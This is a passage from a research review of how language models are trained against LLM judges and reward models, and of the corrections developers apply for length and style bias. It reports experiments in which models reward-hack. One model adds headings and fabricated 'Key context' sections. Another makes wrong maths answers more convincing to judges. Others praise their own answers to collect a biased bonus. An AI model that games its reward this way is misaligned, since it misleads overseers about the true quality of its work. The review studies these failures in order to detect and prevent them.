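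A higher maths score doesn't prove that a model has learned to prefer correct answers. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, sampled solutions to 3,500 maths problems from one model and used them to train another, Nemotron-8B. They made four versions of the data, in which the preferred and rejected solutions were each either correct or incorrect. The trained models scored between 71.9% and 73.0% on maths tests, up from about 71.1% before training. Training the model to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones worked best, but even the reverse helped slightly.

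Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. The differences are small enough that chance could account for some of them, and the base model was already good at maths. In another experiment, they used the same model to write all the losing responses and increasingly capable models to write the winning ones. Maths scores barely changed, but scores on science and coding tests rose. An LLM judge rated the reasoning in the winning responses as increasingly better than in the losing ones, which is consistent with their explanation but relies on the judge's ratings being accurate.

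### How much of the gain only judges saw

*Olmo 3* compares datasets and shows how far judged results can differ from checkable ones. The first column of figures below averages eight tests with known answers or automatic checks, including MATH, IFEval and coding problems. The second gives the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2. All the training data consisted of sampled answers.

| Preference data | Eight checkable tests | AlpacaEval 2 |
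|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 23.8 |
| Data from Olmo 2 | 58.1 | 35.2 |
| Newer judge and stronger writers | 56.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak writers added and the worst answer as loser | 58.7 | 47.0 |
| Large model over small model | 59.0 | 46.1 |
| Last two combined | 61.7 | 49.8 |

*Olmo 3* reports that after an update to the judge and the models that wrote the answers, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 12.3 points over the Olmo 2 data, while the average on the checkable tests fell by 1.7. The developers suspect that nearly all the new answers were good, so the winning and losing answers no longer differed meaningfully. A judge's stylistic preferences should have the most influence when the answers are this close in quality. Adding weak models as writers and choosing the worst answer as the loser restored the checkable scores and barely lowered the AlpacaEval win rate.

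The final mixture raised the average over nine tests by 8.4 points, about a third of which came from AlpacaEval. The share is almost the same for Geng and colleagues' best dataset, where AlpacaEval accounts for 2.2 points of a 6.1-point average gain over 11 tests. Most of the improvement in both projects therefore came from tests that don't rely on a judge to choose between answers.

The evidence from revisions is more divided. CLAIR's main result comes from questions with known answers, but a stronger model wrote the revisions. Refine-n-Judge is closer to a pipeline in which one model improves and judges its own work, but Cayir and colleagues report only results from LLM judges for their fine-tuned models.

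## What models learn from reinforcement learning against a judge

Several experiments have used a judge's score as the reward and a hidden check to find out what the model learned. Their policies write fresh answers instead of revising drafts, so the results don't show whether revision would help or hurt. Rewrites of one draft usually differ less in substance than independent answers do, which would give style more influence, but a sound draft might also keep the policy close to correct content.

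### A model that learned headings and bullets

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case found by accident. Su's team was using GRPO to train four small models to answer questions, solve maths problems and decline unanswerable questions. They trained each model on four mixtures of tasks, for a total of 16 runs. For general-knowledge questions from the HotpotQA dataset, GPT-4o compared the model's answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the answer correct and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o also marked the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training.

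Fifteen runs looked normal. In the other, which trained Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, the judge's pass rate on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps and then shot up to about 95%. Su's team then checked whether each answer contained the reference answer or its main words. These are the results for a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training:

| Qwen3-4B | Judge's pass rate | Answers containing the reference |
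|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| After training on HotpotQA only | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| After training on a mixture of tasks | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The judge passed 47 answers from the model trained on HotpotQA, and 40 of them did not contain the reference answer. Text matching can miss correct answers that are worded differently. But before training, only one of the eight answers that the judge passed lacked the reference answer, so text matching doesn't seem to miss many correct answers.

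Both pass rates come from the judge, the 95% from a curve that tracks the model during training and the 31.3% from the snapshot at the end. Su considers the snapshot cleaner but doesn't explain the difference, which is too large to be due to chance alone with 150 questions. Either the pass rate fell before training ended or the two evaluations differed in some other way. The curve is therefore a better guide to when the behaviour appeared than to its extent.

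The model had learned a distinctive layout. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a "Key context" section, compared with at most 13%. The answers were also longer, with more bullets and bold type. Su treats these changes as formatting, but also describes the "Key context" sections as fabricated. Invented context changes the substance of an answer, and may have made the answers more persuasive than headings alone would have. The judge had the correct answer while grading. Random error doesn't explain the result either, because when Su's team repeated the marking five times, at least 95% of the answers got the same grade every time.

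To test whether the layout was responsible, the team asked GPT-4o to add structure to each model's answers without changing their content, and then had the judge mark them again. The untrained model's pass rate on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the reformatting. Su concludes that the judge is biased towards structured answers. But the reformatting model could have supplied correct answers itself, since it probably knew many that the small model didn't. The larger gain with GPT-5 fits that explanation too. Su doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference answer, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

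The team later replaced the judge's long prompt, which had worked examples and rules for unusual cases, with a five-line prompt to check only whether the answer means the same as the reference. Su reports no reward hacking in many further runs. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was already rare. The original judge supplied rewards in 12 of the 16 runs, and reward hacking appeared in one of those 12. At that rate, 15 more runs with the old prompt would have about a 27% chance of showing no reward hacking.

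### Convincing errors in self-play

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) produced a failure that had little to do with formatting. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of a set of school maths problems from GSM8K, then judged them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou paired an answer the model had accepted with one it had rejected and trained the model on these pairs with DPO, for two rounds. This is strictly preference training, but as in reinforcement learning, the model learned from verdicts on answers it had just written.

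To keep accuracy low, Zhou had the model answer in a compact format without extended reasoning. On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, averaged over three runs, while accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training had faulty arithmetic but were tidy and, on average, shorter than before, so a penalty for length or formatting wouldn't have caught them. They were errors of substance that had become more convincing, like the invented evidence in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

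The model's wrong answers also convinced other judges. After training, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and the larger Qwen3-14B accepted 77%, up from 57%. Zhou then formed a panel of judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families that accepted an answer only if all three did. In one run, the panel still accepted 55% of the errors, compared with the 47% expected if the judges had made independent mistakes. The average over three runs was 65%. Using the panel as the reward made the problem worse. The share of errors the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a judge not used in training rose from 56% to 85%.

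Accuracy stayed flat partly because the model could learn little in this setting from any reward. When Zhou rewarded correct answers directly, accuracy rose by only about three percentage points. But the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed in that control, so the judge's reward explains the inflated pass rate.

### How large the gap can get

Zhou derives a limit on the gap between a judge's pass rate and true accuracy. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and m the share of correct answers that it rejects. Then

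pass rate = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a)f − a·m ≤ 1 − a

Because a judge can pass at most 100% of answers, the gap between its pass rate and the model's accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. Training pushed the gap close to this limit. Before training, the gap was 0.507 out of a possible 0.791, or 64%. After training, accuracy was 0.202, and Zhou measured a gap of 0.735 out of a possible 0.798, or 92%. The table gives results for other settings, with the limit based on accuracy before training.

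| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths without reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, maths without reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

When a model is usually right, the judge has few errors to accept, so the gap stays small even if the judge is poor at spotting errors. In the maths setting with reasoning, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers that remained.

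Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge. In three of the five runs, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy. Su's case also appeared in only one of several similar runs, so one run without this problem is poor evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the maths problems by itself, so it was accepting errors it could have caught. Telling it to solve each problem independently before scoring didn't help much, as it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted a candidate as correct only if the two answers matched. The judge now accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, although it could still see the candidate's solution. This test used only 128 problems, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer.

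If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the candidate's, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate, which was about 7% here. In the earlier test the false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times higher, so the judge must have been following the candidate's solution instead of working out its own.

Zhou also used a version of this judge as the reward, having it solve each problem before seeing the candidate's solution. It accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs. The change prevented a false improvement, but accuracy still didn't rise, as expected given how little the model gained from rewards for correct answers.

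Having the judge answer first helps only if it can solve the problem. On programming tasks, Zhou had judges select among 16 programs for each problem, then measured the gap between how often a judge passed the programs it chose and how often those programs passed hidden tests. Answering first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a judge with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

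Some of the benefit may also come from the judge's extra reasoning. In the experiment with Gemma, the judge that solved problems first had reasoning switched on and up to 2,048 tokens, while the judge that only scored answers had 256. The comparison also requires an answer that a program can match exactly. Essays have no such answer, so developers have to try other methods for them, such as debate training or judges that reason before they score.

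### Expert prose and better rubrics

A judge of writing can also have the wrong standard. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) removed one section, such as the introduction, from well-written research papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol write a replacement of similar length. As judges, the same two models preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When they scored the sections against model-written rubrics, the replacement won every time.

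Some of these verdicts may have been right, since a published section isn't always better than its replacement. But the rubrics were flawed because they listed claims, methods and results from the whole paper. A section that summarised everything scored well, while an original that left details for later lost points. The judges were rewarding completeness, which is normally part of substance, where a good writer would have been selective.

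Li and colleagues responded by having a model repeatedly rewrite the instructions for producing rubrics so that human originals would score higher than model-written sections. On held-out papers, the average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 for the originals and fell from 7.6 to 2.7 for the model's sections. The new rubrics gave more credit for economy and for keeping to the purpose of the section. They seem to measure more than whether a person wrote the text, since the originals outscored GPT-5.6's sections by 1.39 points for the best-written papers but by only 0.37 for the worst.

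The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B with the new rubrics as the reward. In blind comparisons, they preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on story continuations. They knew their papers well, but they had also designed the method and made few comparisons. They didn't compare the trained model with one trained on the original rubrics, so the votes are better evidence for training against a judge than for changing the rubrics.

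Even this successful training at first overfit to the rubrics it used. After the first round on paper sections, the model's score on those rubrics rose from 8.1 to 11.0, on a scale where the human original gets 10. Its score on a second set of rubrics, which it hadn't trained on, fell from 10.4 to 7.0. A further round of training with both sets brought the second score back to 10.4.

In the story task, the model's average sentence length grew from 13 words to 27, while the human texts averaged 17. Adding a reward for matching the human texts on features that a program can count, including sentence length, cut the average to 20 words without lowering the rubric score. Li and colleagues also had to set a target length for each text, because without one the models wrote paper sections two or three times as long as the originals and tended to score higher for it. Length penalties are another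 way to limit this growth.

### A reward with several parts

Weng and colleagues avoided relying on a single judgement. As Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, GPT-5 first wrote a rubric for each training prompt. Another model turned explicit requirements, such as word limits, into small programs that check them. During training, a judge marked each rubric item and also gave the whole answer a score for overall quality. For prompts with explicit requirements, the reward was

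reward = (rubric score + share of checks passed + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

All three scores run from 0 to 1. The weight α fell steadily from 1 to 0 over 800 steps, so the judge's overall impression lost its influence. Weng and colleagues reasoned that answers to one prompt become more alike in overall quality as training goes on.

Researchers compared several rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the prompts and other settings the same. A program scores responses on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GPT-4.1 scores responses on WritingBench.

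| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and program checks | 69.2 | 59.3 |

Training against the Skywork reward model raised the judged writing score by 8.3 points but slightly lowered the score on explicit instructions. On WritingBench alone, it looked almost as good as the full combination. The program checks used in training resemble those in IFEval, which may explain part of their benefit, but the judge-based rewards raised the IFEval score by more than seven points without those checks.

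Human raters also preferred the trained model. Three non-expert raters compared its answers with the untrained model's on 150 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. By majority vote, they preferred the trained model in 50.7% of pairs and the untrained one in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. A panel of four LLM judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of pairs and the untrained one in 13.3%, with fewer ties. The human raters assessed overall quality and didn't check facts against a reference, so better presentation may account for some of their votes.

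The training did not appear to harm reasoning on tests with known answers. Weng and colleagues trained two larger models in the same way. GLM-4.7-Flash went from 51.6% to 58.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and improved slightly on school maths. Qwen3-30B-A3B changed by less than one point on each of three tests.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can magnify small stylistic differences. Weng and colleagues multiplied by a fixed number instead, which may also have limited the influence of these differences. In a trial run, this version learned faster and scored higher on IFEval.

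### Why some runs succeed and others fail

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers measured success. Su and Zhou checked answers against known correct ones, while the strongest evidence for the two writing methods comes from readers' preferences. Readers might well have approved of the convincing errors in Zhou's study. But the IFEval and reasoning results don't depend on readers, so measurement probably doesn't explain all of the contrast.

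What a model learns seems to depend on what it is able to improve. A small model can learn few new facts from being told that an answer is right or wrong, and Zhou's model had no room to reason. The sampled answers therefore varied little in correctness, which gave a judge little difference in correctness to reward. A model can sometimes already follow a word limit or choose what to leave out of an introduction, so training can make it do so more often. This matches the earlier calculation, in which selection favours style when candidates differ little in substance. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, similarly found that models exploited a judge only on hard prompts, starting with a flaw that the model already triggered often and the judge often accepted.

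A judge's biases also affect what a model learns. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding known biases to a judge. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions. In each run, answers earned a bonus of 0.5 for one of four features: particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. In six of the eight combinations of feature and question type, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. That score also came from an LLM judge, so it is only an approximate measure of quality.

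In the instruction-following runs, exploitation began at step 116 for particular words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. Features more strongly associated with good answers early in training were exploited sooner. The odds ratios were 1.09 for the words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise, where a ratio above 1 means that the feature is more common in good answers than in bad ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewards for good answers also reinforce whatever features come with them. If so, biases toward headings and extra detail would be easy to exploit, because both often accompany good answers.

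Two of the three models that exploited a bonus still improved slightly on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. The model's score was 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. The models that exploited the bonuses for words and blessings scored 44.4 and 43.2, but the one that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1. On an instruction-following test scored by a program, all three did worse than before training.

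Rewards that don't depend only on a judge's opinion can limit the damage. *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained against a GPT-5 judge wrote answers about 30% longer than models whose rewards came partly from fixed rules. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about each solution. Accuracy improved strongly at first, then levelled off. When the researchers continued training long after that, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 10% of the prompts, or even 1%, prevented the collapse. Su's judge had the correct answer for every question and still passed answers that didn't contain it, so having the correct answer helps only if the judge bases its verdict on it.

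## Adjusting scores for length and style

Developers can also keep a biased judge and correct its scores. If a judge favours long answers, developers can estimate how much length adds to a score and subtract that amount. Some corrections apply only when people compare finished models, while others change the reward during training. Correcting the reward is riskier, because the model adapts to the corrected score too.

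### Correcting win rates

On AlpacaEval, the raw win rate is the share of questions on which an LLM judge prefers a model's answer to a baseline model's. In 2024 Yann Dubois, Percy Liang and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced a length-controlled version, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were always equally long. They fit this formula to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ·tanh(d/s) + ψ·γ)

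θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, d is how much longer its answer is, and s is the standard deviation of d across the questions. φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The function tanh levels off, so the first hundred extra characters count for more than the tenth hundred. The last term allows for the difficulty of the question, γ, and for how much difficulty affects this model compared with the baseline, ψ. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities.

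Suppose a model's answers are 100 characters longer than the baseline's on half the questions and 500 characters longer on the other half. The judge prefers them 55% of the time in the first half and 65% in the second, so the raw win rate is 60%. The standard deviation of d is 200 characters, which makes tanh(d/s) 0.462 and 0.987. In log-odds, the two win rates are 0.201 and 0.619. If question difficulty plays no part, then

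φ = (0.619 − 0.201) / (0.987 − 0.462) ≈ 0.80

θ = 0.201 − 0.80 × 0.462 ≈ −0.17

The length-controlled win rate is σ(−0.17), or 46%, so the model now loses to the baseline.

The data in this example contain no answers of equal length, so the 46% is an extrapolation. The formula also assumes that the judge preferred the longer answers because of their length. If the model wrote 500 extra characters on the questions where it had more relevant content to include, part of its 65% reflects better answers, and the correction removes that part.

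Dubois and colleagues found that controlling for answer length raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. But the control is only partial. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's length-controlled win rate still varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested answer length changed.

Chatbot Arena has a similar correction for its human votes, which Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang introduced in August 2024. The Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, and style control adds a term for each of four features:

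P(A wins) = σ(θ_A − θ_B + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + b₃f₃ + b₄f₄)

Each f is the relative difference between the two answers on one feature, (x_A − x_B) / (x_A + x_B), divided by the standard deviation of that difference. In that first analysis, the coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If two models were equally good, an answer one standard deviation ahead on length would win about 56% of votes, and one equally far ahead on lists would win less than 51%.

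When the analysts left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers tend to have more lists, so this coefficient included part of the effect of length. The correction can remove only the effects of features in the regression, and a confident tone is not one of these four.

### Correcting rewards

The simplest correction to a reward is a fixed price per character:

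corrected reward = r − 0.001 × characters

An answer that is 500 characters longer than its rival must then score at least half a point higher to win. This assumes that every extra character is worth the same on every question, and that 0.001 suits the reward model's scale, which varies between models.

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate the price from the scores themselves. They treat each reward as true quality plus a bias that depends only on length. To estimate the bias at a given length, they fit a smooth curve, r̂, through the rewards of many answers, giving the most weight to answers of similar length. The corrected difference between answers A and B is

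r(A) − r(B) − [r̂(length of A) − r̂(length of B)]

The adjustment subtracts from each answer's score the average score for answers of its length. If answer A scores 2.0 and the average for its length is 1.8, while answer B scores 1.5 and the average for its length is 1.0, A's lead of 0.5 becomes a deficit of 0.3. This method needs no retraining and handles 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor. But it assumes that long answers are on average no better than short ones, that the bias changes smoothly with length, and that there are enough answers at every length.

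Across 33 reward models, calibration raised scores on the RewardBench test by 3.1 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the fixed penalty. The effect on individual models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 9.

Average scores can hide the effects of such a correction. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) applied both corrections to two reward models and tested them on RM-Bench, where style favours the correct answer in the easy split and the wrong answer in the hard split.

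| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM with penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM with calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX with penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX with calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Calibration made GRM nearly neutral between styles. It changed FsfairX's preference for elaborate answers into a clear preference for plain ones, about half as strong (a gap of 20 points between the easy and hard splits, compared with 39 before). Overall accuracy stayed the same.

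A re-test by Lamparth and colleagues suggests one reason calibration can overshoot. They generated 64 answers to each of several hundred questions and scored them with five reward models. On AlpacaEval questions, calibration cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all the answers pooled together. But among answers to the same question, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and three models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On school maths, picking the best of 64 answers with one calibrated reward model lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

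The two correlations can differ because some questions call for long answers and also tend to receive high scores. A curve fitted to all questions includes this pattern in its estimate of length bias, so the correction is too large when the judge compares two answers to the same question. A revision pipeline always compares versions of the same answer, so a correction fitted across questions could easily make its choices worse. The effects on judged quality were small, however, with length-controlled win rates of 48.2% to 51.2% for the calibrated choices against the uncalibrated ones.

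Shinoda and colleagues also used the corrected rewards to pick preference pairs and trained Llama-3-8B on them with DPO. Their own method finds the units in a reward model whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, bold type, exclamation marks or words copied from the question, then holds those units, less than 2% of the total, at their median values.

| Reward used to pick pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average characters |
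|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.1% | 32.1% | 1,968 |
| GRM | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 |
| GRM with penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 |
| GRM with calibration | 39.8% | 47.6% | 2,119 |
| GRM with fixed units | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 |

The penalty raised the length-controlled win rate by 7 points and lowered the raw win rate by 7. Both rates come from the same judge, so we can't tell from them whether the shorter answers lost padding or useful content. Fixing the units improved both win rates and barely changed the length, so the gain must come from something other than brevity. But on RM-Bench's hard split, the fix raised GRM's score only from 45.7% to 47.6%, which suggests most of the stylistic preference remained.

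### Training a reward model to ignore length

Other methods change how the reward model learns. ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues published in 2024, gives one network two outputs, or heads, called q for quality and l for length. Their sum has to predict people's preferences, while extra terms in the loss push everything related to length into l:

loss = preference loss(q + l) + λ·(|corr(q, length)| − corr(l, length))

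Another term keeps the two heads from using the same internal signals. After training, the developers discard l and use q as the reward. The method assumes that the relationship between length and reward is linear, and that anything correlated with length can be removed.

Chen and colleagues reported that ODIN's quality head had almost no correlation with length, and that its policies scored better than ordinary ones at the same answer length. Later attempts to reproduce the benefit were less successful. According to Lamparth and colleagues, ODIN's policy in one attempt won 28% of comparisons with an uncorrected policy and lost 31%, although the comparison was made at a fixed training step instead of at matched length. In another, there was a large drop in performance, but the ODIN policy also did worse than the model it started from, so the training may have failed.

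The relationship between length and reward is often curved. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) train a small second network to predict the reward from length alone. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps. The small network learns the current bias, then the reward model learns to predict preferences while staying uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. The fitted curve rose steeply for short answers, flattened for longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly at the end. A fixed penalty per character would therefore penalize long answers too much. Length-controlled win rates rose in all seven settings they reported, and the answers got shorter.

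#### Counterfactual pairs

Another approach is to build training pairs so that length no longer predicts the winner. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) start with a pair in which the reward model prefers the longer answer, A, to the shorter one, B. They rewrite A at B's length and B at A's length, several times each, without changing the meaning. If more than half of these changes reverse the verdict, they conclude that length decided it. They then add a training pair in which B beats the version of A rewritten to B's length. They also degrade the content of an answer without changing its length, for example by removing details or swapping in other information, and train the model to prefer the original.

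The method requires changing an answer's length without changing its meaning, which a classifier checks. It also assumes that when two answers are equally long, any remaining preference reflects their content. The earlier tests of headings and hedges contradict that assumption, because both affected judges' ratings of answers of similar length. If the reward model prefers B for its confident tone, the new pair reinforces that preference. In the one model family that Kim and colleagues trained, the length-controlled win rate rose from 19% to 37% and answers became shorter.

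#### Information-based debiasing

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, state the goal with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero for unrelated quantities and, unlike a correlation, it picks up curved relationships. If V is the reward model's verdict on a pair and b is the unwanted feature, such as which answer is longer, training should maximise

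I(V; question and answers) − λ·I(V; b)

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for a large network, so Li and colleagues use bounds. The ordinary preference loss replaces the first term. For the second, a small classifier predicts b from the reward model's internal representation of the two answers. The reward model is trained to make b harder to predict while still predicting preferences. Developers have to name each bias in advance and label it in the data.

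Li and colleagues showed that a small amount of biased data can teach a reward model to prefer certain formatting. They added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting to the training data. Pairs in which the bold version won made up 0.7% of the data, and pairs in which the list version won made up 1.4%. An ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With the correction, these rates fell to 51% and 52%. Deleting the biased pairs worked just as well on this test but lowered accuracy on RewardBench.

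The correction reduced the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.47. After reinforcement learning with the information-based reward, Llama-3.1-8B's average on nine tests with known answers rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, while training with a fixed length penalty lowered it to 61.4%. A second model improved with both, from 55.7% to 59.3% with the information-based reward and to 56.5% with the penalty. The small change in length bias seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, so the method may also have helped in some other way.

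### When a penalty moves the problem

A model that can no longer raise its score by writing more may find another way to raise it. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. To test for it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO against a Skywork reward model, using the reward

R − λ·(tokens / 100)

The experiment used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value. After training, each model answered 1,000 trivia questions in its own words and stated how likely it was to be right. It also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

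| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Trivia questions right | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Multiple-choice questions right | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Training without the penalty didn't change accuracy or confidence. With the strongest penalty, answers became shorter, but accuracy on trivia questions fell by 15 percentage points while the model's stated confidence rose slightly. That confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model's multiple-choice score on MMLU didn't change, so checking only length and MMLU would have missed these problems.

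Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty encouraged the model to drop hedges. Hedges add tokens, and Fein and colleagues found that reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores anyway. This account is plausible but incomplete, because confidence rose by only 4 points. Most of the growth in the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from extra wrong answers, which dropping hedges wouldn't cause. Lamparth and colleagues also didn't check whether the reward model gave higher scores to confident answers during these runs, or whether the penalised model refused more questions.

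The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes at λ = 4 are small enough that they could be due to chance. The penalty at λ = 8 was also severe. At about four characters per token, it subtracts 0.02 points per character, which is 20 times the usual 0.001, although reward models have different scales.

The milder penalty tested by Li and colleagues had different side effects. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the same trivia dataset rose from 33% to 47%, as it did with most of the other rewards they tried, but its MMLU score fell from 72% to 65% and its school maths score fell from 84% to 76%. It is hard to predict from these two experiments which ability a length penalty will harm.

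### Why a fixed test set can't tell

Developers usually check a correction by confirming, on a fixed set of answers, that the reward no longer rises with length and still ranks good answers above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can determine whether the correction removed the bias or moved it elsewhere, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

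The proof uses a judge whose score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, of which only quality matters to the reader. The correction subtracts length, leaving confidence plus quality. The three features are unrelated in the test set, so the correction looks perfect.

As in the earlier calculation, training shifts each feature's average by the feature's covariance with the score among the starting model's answers, divided by β. If β is 1, removing length from the score therefore changes average confidence and average quality by minus their respective covariances with length among those answers.

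Suppose four starting models differ only in how these features correlate in their answers. Every feature has a variance of 1, so covariance and correlation are the same. The proof holds for any small positive number in place of 0.1.

| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but confidence shifts |
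| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias relocated |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test set, the judge and the correction are the same in all four cases, so any score calculated from them must be the same too, even though the correction helps two models and harms the other two. Adding more test questions or measuring more features doesn't fix this, because the missing information is about the starting model's own answers.

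In the proof, relocation means a shift in any other irrelevant feature, so the drop in confidence in the third row counts as relocation. If long answers contained more hedges, length and confidence would be negatively correlated, and removing length would raise confidence, as it did in the experiment.

The proof shows that these cases can occur, but not how often. It doesn't apply when the test answers come from the starting model itself, because developers can then reweight them by exp(score/β) to predict the result of training. This prediction becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely gives.

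Scores on fixed tests still partly predict how well a reward model will work in use. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, researchers trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from best-of-n selection and 0.61 with results from reinforcement learning. These correlations are strong enough to help choose a reward model to try, but too weak to establish that a correction for length or style works.

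### Measuring the trained model

The remedy is to look at what the optimized model writes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-n selection or a short training run twice, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one. Developers should then compare the two sets of outputs on correctness and at least length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). Repeating the comparison with a starting model from another family would show whether the result depends on the starting model.

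The change in quality and the shifts in other features define the four outcomes, so measuring both is enough to tell the outcomes apart, and the proof of this is short. The method is harder to apply in practice because it requires a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward's biases, and it can rule out relocation only to features that someone has measured.

Lamparth and colleagues also advise reporting the spread of the scores before and after a correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect as doubling β, so the trained model stays closer to its starting point. Without the spread, readers could mistake a weaker training signal for a successful correction.

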